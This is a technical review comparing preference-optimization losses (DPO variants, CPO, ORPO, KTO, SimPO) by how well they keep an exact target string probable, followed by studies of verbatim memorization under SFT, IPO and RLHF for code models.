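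The same table supports using preference pairs. DPO with the likelihood term scored 7.9 points higher on GSM8K than SFT on the preferred solutions, and 5.0 points higher on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.9 higher on MATH. Pang and colleagues found that SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much. Adding the pairwise loss lowered the probability of incorrect solutions while the probability of correct ones kept rising. This loss could also help with exact rules, where training on correct examples may make violations that resemble them more likely too.

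These tests used greedy decoding and required an exact match only for the short final answer, while the reasoning before it could take many forms. The model had also written nearly all the preferred solutions itself, so it already gave them a reasonable probability. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the likelihood term is necessary when answers come from elsewhere, as a legal notice or a prescribed template would.

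Three further rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, then 81.1%, then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so new data from the updated model mattered more than the amount of data. All the later rounds included the likelihood term, so the ablation covers only the first round.

### DPOP, a penalty for falling below the reference

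The DPOP loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* raises the preferred answer only when it has become less likely than under the reference model:

$$\ell_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\Delta_\theta(y_w)\big)\big]\Big).$$

If the preferred answer is at or above its reference probability, the maximum is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Below that level, the penalty grows as the answer's log probability falls. With $\lambda = 5$, each unit of log probability that the preferred answer loses raises the loss as much as six units did before. The loss is then 0.489 for the ending with the target at 0.60 and 1.10 for the ending with the target at 0.01.

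*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in this design. A large enough drop in the rejected answer's probability can outweigh any penalty. In the second ending, lowering that probability from 0.0001 to $10^{-9}$ brings the DPOP loss back to 0.489, with the target still at 0.01. The loss can fall to zero as the rejected answer's probability does, whatever positive probability the target has.

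The penalty also does nothing to raise a preferred answer's probability above its reference value. In the shared-state example, DPO lowers the probability of "No" whenever it is above its starting value, and the penalty raises it whenever it is below, so it stays close to where it began. Cho and colleagues observed something similar in a small network trained on four prompts with four possible answers each. DPOP prevented the preferred answers from losing probability, but for one prompt the probability hardly moved from its reference value, while DPO+NLL raised it.

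DPOP helps keep a target's probability from falling, which is mostly what a target needs when its probability is already 0.95. This is not enough for a string that the model almost never writes, because its probability must rise enormously rather than stay near the reference level.

### How much weight to give the term

Cho and colleagues also criticize DPO+NLL, mainly because its results depend on the likelihood term's weight, $\alpha$. The gradient on the preferred answer is scaled by $k + \alpha$, where $k$ comes from DPO and can never exceed $\beta$. At the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term therefore contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to raising the preferred answer's likelihood. As the margin grows, $k$ goes to zero and $\alpha$ stays the same, so training on the preferred answer increasingly resembles plain SFT.

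They plotted the loss for a preferred answer with a reference probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. With a weight of 0.01 or 0.1 on the likelihood term, the loss looked much like DPO's, and with a weight of 10 the likelihood term dominated the loss. A weight of 1 gave the intended shape. The plots show what the loss favours, but not whether a weight of 1 would also be best for a language model.

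The tenfold figure applies only when the likelihood term is summed over tokens. Pang and colleagues averaged it, so for a 200-token solution a weight of 1 contributes 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. The two contributions are equal only when the margin reaches about 29. The criticism is much stronger for summed terms, or for late training, than for the early steps of the reasoning experiments.

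In a deliberately extreme test, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs with each loss. DPO lowered the probability of both answers, while DPO+NLL pushed the probability of preferred answers towards 100% and that of rejected ones towards zero. They treat this as over-optimization, and the model's reply to a simple equation, an endless series of fractions, supports that interpretation.

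Only part of this criticism applies to exact reproduction, where the goal is a probability near 100% on the target. The broken reply still matters, because a model that recites one notice perfectly but can no longer answer other questions is rarely acceptable. But the likelihood term was probably not the main cause. The estimated KL divergence from the reference model was 372 with DPO alone, 347 with DPO+NLL and 240 with DPOP, and the model trained with DPO alone also fell into repetition on the same equation.

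### Limiting the reward for lowering the rejected answer

As an alternative, Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which keeps the form of DPO but replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this quantity cannot fall below half the rejected answer's reference probability. Reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore widens the measured margin by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Any further increase in the margin has to come from the preferred answer.

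For a single pair, the loss is provably lowest when the preferred answer has a probability of 1. If the loss never rises during training, the preferred answer also provably keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. This guarantee is of little use for a string that starts with a probability of one in a trillion. In DPO, a fall in the rejected answer's probability can remove the gradient that raises the target's probability. The likelihood term prevents this, which is more useful than the guarantee.

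They compared the losses on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, and on GSM8K. The models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Loss | IFEval score, 0.5B | IFEval score, 7B | GSM8K accuracy, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45% |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04% |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91% |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95% |

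BDPO came first in every column, but the differences are small. Each configuration ran once, and the scores come from the best combination of learning rate and training length for each loss. IFEval has 541 prompts, so at an accuracy of around 20%, the sampling error is nearly two points. The likelihood term's gains of 0.7 and 0.8 points on IFEval are too small to show that it improves rule-following.

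On GSM8K, adding the term gave slightly worse results than leaving it out, whereas Pang and colleagues found a gain of 11 points. An initial SFT stage cannot explain the discrepancy, because their gain was just as large after one. Other differences between the experiments include model size and the source of the solutions. The smaller model trained on solutions from an existing dataset, UltraInteract, so the large gain may depend on training with the model's own solutions.

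### The trade-off between probability and margin

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, keep the preferred answer probable by making the rejected one count for less. They multiply its part of the margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - f\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big).$$

If both log probabilities rise by a constant $c$, the expression in brackets now rises by $(1-f)\,c$. The loss is no longer shift-invariant, and training favours outcomes in which both answers are more probable.

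Their theorem compares one step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same weights. Leaving out positive factors, the preferred answer's log probability gains an extra

$$(1-f)\; g_w\cdot g_l,$$

and the margin changes by an extra

$$(1-f)\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

When the gradients point in similar directions, the first quantity is positive. The second is negative unless the preferred answer's gradient is long enough to make the inner product exceed $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. In a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the first was positive for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback, and the second was negative for 81.7%. So for most pairs, making the preferred answer more probable also shrinks the margin.

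In the experiments too, lower values of $f$ made the preferred answers more probable and reduced the share of pairs with a positive margin. At $f = 0.95$, Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out preferred answers, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so these figures correspond to mean probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05. At those averages, a 40-token answer would have a probability of about $10^{-26}$, compared with $10^{-51}$ for DPO. Both are too low for sampling to produce the answer in practice.

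The effect on chat quality was less clear. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rated answers out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$, 6.44 with $f = 0.95$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. The up-and-down pattern near 1 suggests a lot of noise, but strong shifts did worse for both models tested. Values of $f$ near 1 consistently beat DPO in another comparison, where a judging model saw the dataset's preferred answer and took into account how close each reply came to it.

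For the two endings at $\beta = 0.1$, the losses in this section compare as follows:

| Loss | Target at 0.60 | Target at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha = 0.2$, summed | 0.591 | 1.410 |
| DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.489 | 1.097 |
| BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.579 | 0.777 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.495 | 0.503 |

All four changes favour the more probable target, but DPO-Shift at this setting does so only slightly. A smaller $f$ would strengthen that preference and give up more of the margin. This is often a good trade when the goal is a single exact string, because a wide margin over one wrong answer has little value if the correct answer remains rare. It is a worse trade when the model must apply a rule to new prompts, because the contrast with violations may help it learn what the rule forbids.

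### When the term makes chat worse

The strongest evidence against likelihood terms comes from a test of chat quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with several losses meant to prevent displacement. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.4% for DPO, 4.3% for DPO+NLL and 4.5% for DPOP. The model had scored 3.7% before preference training, so DPO+NLL and DPOP achieved only a small part of DPO's improvement.

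They do not report the weight of the likelihood term or track the preferred answers' probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether the term prevented displacement but still hurt quality, or whether a different weight would have done better. Another of their experiments suggests why imitation might hurt. Training with SFT on only the preferred answers produced a win rate of 0.3%, which they attribute to the dataset, whose preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but not necessarily good enough to copy.

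An exact target does not have this defect, so the same loss can harm chat but be suitable for reproduction, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' results.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues propose MixDPO, which applies the two losses to separate pairs instead of adding them. It first applies DPO to pairs with clearly different quality ratings, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then applies SFT to the preferred answers in the remaining pairs, about 7,400 of 61,000, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. The win rate rose to 14.4%, but on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, MixDPO scored 16.6% against DPO's 20.4%. Raising the threshold to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to SFT, lowered the win rate to 3.8%.

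The selection rule would work badly for exact strings. A correct notice and a near-copy with one wrong digit should have very different ratings, so MixDPO would treat the pair as easy and apply DPO, even though near-copies are where the target's probability most needs to be raised directly. The order of the stages is more promising. If SFT on the target comes last, no later preference step can lower the target's probability again. Pang, Zhu and colleagues did not test exact reproduction, so both points are inferences from how the two losses work.

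### What developers use

Some released models were also trained with likelihood terms. Cho and colleagues cite the technical report on Nvidia's 2024 model Nemotron-4 340B as an example of DPO+NLL. Pang, Zhu and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 to support adding SFT-like terms to counter displacement.

Such recipes show that developers use a likelihood term, but they provide little evidence of its effect. A developer chooses the data, the learning rate, $\beta$ and the sequence of training stages together, and usually releases one final model. If that model follows formats well, the cause may be the likelihood term, the SFT stage before it or reinforcement learning afterwards. Isolating the term's effect requires a second run that differs only in that term, as in the reasoning ablation. For the same reason, a successful recipe without the term would not prove that the term is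 unnecessary.

Published weights are also hard to compare. Pang and colleagues used a weight of 1 with a term averaged over tokens. For random integers, Wang and colleagues used 0.001 with their version of DPO, at $\beta = 0.01$, and 0.1 with their version of IPO. The largest and smallest of these weights differ by a factor of 1,000, but the effect of a given weight also depends on $\beta$, the form of the preference loss and the length of the answers.

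Hugging Face's open-source library TRL lets developers combine several losses in one training run. Its default is DPO with no likelihood term. The "sft" option adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answers, and all losses get equal weight unless the developer changes the weights. One example in the documentation gives a weight of 0.8 to DPO, 0.2 to a loss that classifies single answers as good or bad, and 1.0 to the likelihood term.

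By default, TRL also limits the prompt and answer together to 1,024 tokens and keeps only the beginning of anything longer. Neither part of the loss would then train the model on the end of a long notice, whatever the weight of the likelihood term.

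## How CPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO compare

CPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO published in 2024. CPO, ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model, while KTO keeps it but does not use preference pairs. For exact reproduction, the most important difference among the four is whether any part of the loss helps keep the target's own probability high.

### CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, designed CPO for machine translation. Its loss for one preference pair is

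$$\ell_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

CPO's loss is the sum of a preference term and a likelihood term with a weight of 1. The preference term is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, so the reference cancels and training needs only one model in memory.

CPO has no reference model, so its comparison term measures whether the target is more probable than the rejected answer. In the earlier example, the DPO loss fell to 0.20 while the rejected answer was still about 150 times as probable as the target. CPO's comparison term is 0.97 in that case, and it falls below 0.69 only when the target becomes the more probable of the two. The term is still shift-invariant because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. If both fall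 by the same amount, only CPO's likelihood term penalizes the drop.

Xu and colleagues derive that term from a constraint that keeps the model close to an ideal model, which they assume gives the preferred answer a probability of 1. The assumption is doubtful for translation, where a sentence has many good renderings, but right for a notice that must appear word for word.

They tested the loss on ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model built on Llama 2. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten translation directions, they collected a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. Two scoring models rated all three, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers. These are the average scores from one of the scoring models, KIWI-XXL, on separate test sets:

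| Training | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

Most of CPO's advantage over DPO comes from the likelihood term. Dropping the reference model adds another point when translating out of English and almost nothing when translating into it. The likelihood term is not enough alone, since SFT on the same answers did much worse than CPO out of English. Training on the comparison term alone also gave lower scores than the full loss. The training pairs were chosen partly with KIWI-XXL, so its scores may be biased towards the resulting model, but four bilingual raters also preferred CPO's output. Their average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6 on 400 Chinese sentences translated into English.

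By contrast, BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.87 to 27.03 after CPO for translation out of English. Xu and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong translation models, which is reasonable when many wordings are correct. The result still shows that a quality score can rise as the output moves away from one fixed text. It does not show that CPO failed to teach its preferred answers, because the test sentences were new and the preferred answer in training was often a machine translation. Xu and colleagues report no log probabilities that would show whether it did.

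In another experiment, they replaced the rejected translations with near-copies of the preferred ones, made by deleting some words and swapping neighbouring ones. The score for translation out of English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13, only slightly above that of the original model. Real mistakes by competent translators were more useful than random damage. A developer teaching an exact string might therefore do better to use the model's own errors as rejected answers than to invent typos.

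### ORPO

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, motivated it by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small model from 2022, on only the preferred answers in Anthropic's preference data. The rejected answers became more probable too, so they added a penalty on them. Write $P(y)$ for the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

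It needs preference pairs but no reference model, and its SFT part directly supports the preferred answer.

Hong and colleagues chose odds because they lead to a milder penalty. If $P$ is 0.9 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the ratio of probabilities is 1.8 and the ratio of odds is 9. For the ratio of probabilities to reach 9, the rejected answer's probability would have to fall to 0.1. A loss based on probabilities therefore pushes the rejected answer's probability much lower to reach the same ratio, which could damage a model that is still learning the task. In a test on UltraFeedback, the probability version quickly drove the rejected answers' log probability below −4. With odds, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

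Using odds also breaks shift invariance. If $P$ for the two answers falls from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.09 and 0.05, the probability ratio is still 1.8, but the odds ratio drops from 9 to 1.9. The two ratios differ only because $P$ is an average per token. The probability of a whole long answer is so close to zero that its odds are practically the same as its probability.

The gradient of ORPO's odds term pushes the preferred answer up $(1-P(y_l))/(1-P(y_w))$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, whereas DPO weights the two pushes equally. If the target has an average token probability of 0.9 and a rejected near-copy has 0.8, the upward push is twice as strong. If the rejected answer has the higher probability, the downward push is stronger.

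The measured log probabilities depend heavily on $\lambda$. In OPT-350M with $\lambda = 1$, the preferred answers gained about as much as under SFT, while the rejected ones lost probability. Hong and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on UltraFeedback with three values:

| $\lambda$ | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
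| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

At $\lambda = 1$, likelihood displacement occurred even though the loss contained a full SFT term. This can happen because, when both answers have an average token probability of 0.5, the upward push in the gradient is twice the downward push. The preferred answer then loses probability if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $2\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, which the main Mistral models in the paper used, the upward push is eleven times as strong as the downward push, so a fall is much less likely.

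The choice of $\lambda$ also affected the model's strengths. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model trained with $\lambda = 1$ did worse than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, which usually have definite answers, but better on humanities, science and role-play. Hong and colleagues suggest that the larger value adapts the model too closely to the preferred answers. That is hard to reconcile with their curves, in which those answers became less probable. The pattern fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that lower probability can help open-ended chat and harm factual recall, but MT-Bench has only about ten questions per category.

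ORPO also produced less varied output than DPO. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average for Phi-2 was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO, and for Llama 2 7B it was 0.90 with ORPO and 0.89 with DPO. Less varied output helps with exact reproduction if the model favors the right string, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether it did.

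### KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from single answers marked good or bad. It borrows from prospect theory, an account in psychology of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $\Delta_\theta(y)$ again denoting the rise in an answer's log probability since the reference model, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for a good answer,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{for a bad answer.}\end{cases}$$

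The reference point $z_0$ in KTO is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Computing it exactly would require slow sampling, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts in a small batch with answers to other prompts. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so the gradient on a good answer always pushes its probability up.

That push fades in both directions. With $z = \Delta_\theta(y) - z_0$, its strength is

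$$\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),$$

which peaks at $z = 0$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is down to 18% of the peak when $z$ is 30 and 3% when $z$ is 50. Consider a string with a starting log probability of −100. If $z_0$ stays near zero, the push will have almost vanished by the time the string has gained 50, although its probability is then only about $10^{-22}$.

KTO's push is the same strength at $z = -50$ as at $z = 50$. It therefore does little to raise a target that has lost a lot of probability, whereas DPO pushes hardest on the pairs the model ranks worst. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a supposedly good answer that is very hard to learn may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but necessary, and suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more epochs. At $\beta = 0.01$, the push is still 94% of its peak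 when $z$ is 50. The loss is then nearly linear in log probability, so training on good answers alone resembles SFT. In their tests, a model trained this way averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for SFT.

The reference point also makes the loss a poor measure of how well the model has learned an exact answer. If a target's probability rises from 0.10 to 1, both $\Delta_\theta$ and the exact KL divergence reach 2.30. They cancel, so the loss on that answer is 0.5, the same as at the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues intend this effect because it discourages crude increases in one answer's probability, but when only one string is correct, the goal is to concentrate all probability on it.

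Good and bad answers still interact when the data is unpaired, because they share the network's weights. In the shared-state example, "No" would gain at the start of training only if its weight were more than three times that of "Never". For balanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting good answers between 1 and 1.5 times as heavily as bad ones. They also report that too high a learning rate makes both kinds of answer less probable relative to the reference model. Exact reproduction also requires more information than a "good" label provides, because the label marks an answer as acceptable but not as the only acceptable one.

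### SimPO

SimPO compares the average log probability per token of the two answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the loss as

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a target for the gap. It needs preference pairs but no reference model, which cut training time by about 20% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation.

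This loss does not keep the absolute probability of the preferred answer high. Average token probabilities of 0.9 for the preferred answer and 0.6 for the rejected one give the same loss as 0.03 and 0.02, because the ratio is 1.5 in both cases. If the preferred answer is 40 tokens long, sampling would produce it 1.5% of the time in the first case and about once in $10^{61}$ attempts in the second.

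SimPO does repair the ranking. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs with a positive DPO margin, the preferred answer still had a lower average log probability than the rejected one. SimPO trains on that average directly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that SimPO's reward ranks answers in the same order as their likelihood at generation, while DPO's often does not.

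Averaging log-probabilities over tokens creates a problem for near-copies. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, the settings used for one Mistral model, the two averages must differ by 0.8 to reach the target gap. For two 40-token strings, that is a total log-probability difference of 32. If a single token has to supply all of it, the correct token must become about 80 trillion times as probable as the wrong one. At that point the gradient is still at half its maximum strength, so training keeps widening the gap long after the model has learned the distinction.

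When Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to require a wider gap between the answers, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the average log probability of the preferred answers fell. Chat quality rose at first and then declined. They describe this as a possible trade-off between separating the answers and keeping their likelihoods well calibrated.

The lack of a reference model leaves more room for such drift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They attribute this to low learning rates and varied data, but accept that a model could reach a low SimPO loss and still produce degenerate output.

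### The formulas side by side

The table shows the value of each loss at the two earlier endings, in which the target is 100 times as probable as the rejected answer. Both answers are assumed to be single tokens, so their summed and averaged log-probabilities are equal. The settings are $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, CPO and KTO, $\lambda = 0.1$ for ORPO, and $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO. Each KTO figure is the sum of the losses on the two answers, calculated with the exact KL divergence.

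| Loss | Data | Reference model | Support for the preferred answer's level | Target at 0.60 | Target at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | None | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| CPO | Pairs | No | Likelihood term | 1.000 | 5.094 |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | SFT term, and slightly the odds | 0.511 | 4.606 |
| KTO | Single labelled answers | Yes | Own gain over a reference point | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | None | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

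CPO and ORPO strongly favour the ending with the more probable target. KTO barely does, because the rejected answer is also less probable in the worse ending, which nearly offsets the target's fall. The KTO loss can improve a good deal without a probable target. If the target's probability falls to one in a million and the rejected answer's falls to $10^{-26}$, the loss is 0.77, lower than in either ending in the table. A probable target still helps, since the loss would be 0.48 if the rejected answer fell that far and the target stayed at 0.60.

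### Head-to-head results

Meng and colleagues made the broadest comparison, tuning each loss separately on models from 2023 and 2024. They measured chat quality on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use GPT-4 models as judges. These scores are weak evidence of exact reproduction, because a judge can prefer an answer that matches no particular text. They also ran GSM8K, which requires one correct final answer.

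The Mistral 7B model in this table had gone through SFT on an open chat dataset before training on UltraFeedback. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on its own answers, ranked by a small reward model. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge, and all figures are percentages:

| Training | Mistral, chat | Mistral, GSM8K | Llama, chat | Llama, GSM8K |
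|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 21.8 | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 33.1 | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 42.2 | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 38.5 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.2 | 44.7 | 50.7 |

SimPO was best at chat for both models and near the bottom in mathematics. CPO and ORPO, the two losses with a likelihood term, did much better in mathematics than DPO and SimPO but gained less in chat. Pang, Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that adding a likelihood term to DPO similarly reduced chat quality.

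Because the training data consisted of general chat prompts, the mathematics results indicate how well each loss preserved an existing ability rather than how well a model learned its preferred answers. The likelihood term is also not the only possible explanation, because KTO has none and still beat DPO in both columns. The pattern did not hold for a third model, Mistral 7B Instruct, where DPO scored 40.3% on GSM8K, compared with 38.7% for CPO and 36.9% for ORPO.

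Ethayarajh and colleagues got a different ranking with a similar Mistral model, also trained on UltraFeedback. KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, DPO 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%, which puts ORPO last, although it came first in the Mistral column above. Their model already scored 39.0% before preference training, compared with 28.1% for the one Meng and colleagues used. Differences in prompting, SFT and tuning can evidently matter as much as the choice of loss.

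The results also depend on the judge. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared answers from Mistral models trained with KTO and DPO against the answers in a chat dataset. Human raters preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 65.2% and 60.0% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments only about two-thirds of the time. Hong and colleagues used a reward model as the judge to compare ORPO with DPO on Anthropic's preference data. ORPO's win rate also depended on model size, rising from 42% at 125 million parameters to 71% at 1.3 billion.

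Meng and colleagues also added an SFT term to SimPO, which isolates the term's effect better than comparing different methods does. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs chosen with a stronger reward model. Adding the term lowered the chat win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% and raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%, still below the 68.7% the model scored before preference training.

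## Tests of verbatim reproduction

Chat ratings and mathematics scores do not measure whether a model can write the preferred answers from its training data word for word. The most direct evidence comes from research on privacy and copyright, which treats verbatim recall of training text as a leak to prevent. A high recall rate in these studies is a favorable result for a developer who wants a model to reproduce an exact string.

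### A test for memorized code

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, measured how often code models returned text from their training data. They had Gemini Ultra write 6,554 short Python programs for an invented library, so the code models were unlikely to have memorized them already. For each test, they removed part of a program, gave the model the text before and after the gap, and had it fill the gap by greedy decoding.

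Their test accepts near-copies. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target, then divides by the length of the longer string. This normalized edit distance ranges from 0 for identical strings to 1, and an output passes at 0.1 or below. In the earlier payment notice, writing "31" for "30" gives a distance of about 0.02, so the wrong notice would pass. Extra text around a correct line doesn't make an output fail either, because the test scores only the best-matching stretch.

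A good code model can fill a gap without memorizing anything, for instance by closing a bracket. Pappu and colleagues therefore left out targets shorter than 10 tokens and targets that resembled something in the prompt. They also ran a control model that had never trained on these programs. A target counts as memorized only if the trained model passes and the control fails.

In 3,562 of the programs, the target was a random line of code. The other 2,992 programs open a file, and in about half of these Pappu and colleagues replaced the file's location with an invented path containing a person's name. They used 100 such paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs. They then compared SFT, RLHF with a reward model trained on this data, and IPO, the pairwise loss that pulls every margin towards one value:

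| Training | Model | Code lines memorized | Planted paths memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Gemini Nano-1, 1.8B | 17.6% | 50% |
| RLHF | Gemini Nano-1, 1.8B | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The results on code lines challenge the view that pairwise objectives teach exact text poorly. After IPO training, the models reproduced nearly a fifth of the lines almost verbatim, about as many as after SFT, even though nothing in the IPO loss requires the preferred answer to become probable. The results on paths support the view, because SFT did far better there.

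### Why a reward model passes on so little text

The gradient for an IPO pair, like that for a DPO pair, contains $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, a sum over the tokens of the preferred answer. Every step therefore carries the exact text, even if the push on the rejected answer partly cancels it. In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, leaving out the KL penalty, a basic update follows

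$$r_\phi(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

Here $y$ is an answer the model has just written, and the reward model only gives it a score. The target's tokens enter the gradient only if the model samples them. If the model would write a path once in a trillion attempts, training will almost never reward that path.

The reward model had learned its data well, giving clearly higher scores to programs with planted paths than to programs with the original ones. Pappu and colleagues then weakened the KL penalty and used a reward model trained only on the programs with file paths, but the language model still showed no sign of having memorized them.

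With the code lines, weakening the penalty made the model fill every gap with "#", which starts a Python comment. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in those programs, and every target had a positive label, so the reward model had probably learned to give comments in general high scores. The language model could score well without learning any of the lines.

Reinforcement learning was better at preserving text that SFT had already taught. In another run, the model had memorized 319 code lines after SFT, and 43% to 47% of them were still memorized after reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not been trained on them. Weaker KL penalties preserved fewer of the planted paths. Their memorization rate was 54.8% after SFT and stayed there with a penalty weight of 0.5, but fell to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005.

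### How comparable the SFT and IPO results are

The gap between SFT and RLHF is reliable because both runs used the same base model and the same control. The SFT and IPO runs differed in both. The SFT control was a version of Gemini Nano-1 with extra training on code, while the IPO control was ordinary Gemma. A control that is worse at filling gaps in code will fail on more lines that a good code model could guess, and the test then counts those lines as memorized. This may have inflated the IPO figures.

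Pappu and colleagues also do not say how they built the IPO pairs. IPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but every code line had a positive label, and the positive and negative path examples were different programs. The rejected answers for the code lines must have come from somewhere else. For the separate dataset used to train the reward model, the team took pieces of code from unrelated programs as negative examples. If they did the same for IPO, the two answers in each pair had little in common. Judging by the chat experiments of Razin and colleagues, this is probably the easy case for a pairwise loss. The rate might have been much lower if the rejected answers had been near-copies of the preferred ones.

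The programs also resemble one another, because Gemini Ultra wrote them from a list of about 150 tasks, with some 40 programs per task. A model could learn a line from other programs for the same task and reproduce it without having memorized that example. A strict control for each line would be a model trained on everything except that program, but training thousands of controls was too expensive, so the single control was trained on none of the programs. Some of the 17.6% and 18.2% may therefore reflect familiarity with the invented library, which either loss could teach.

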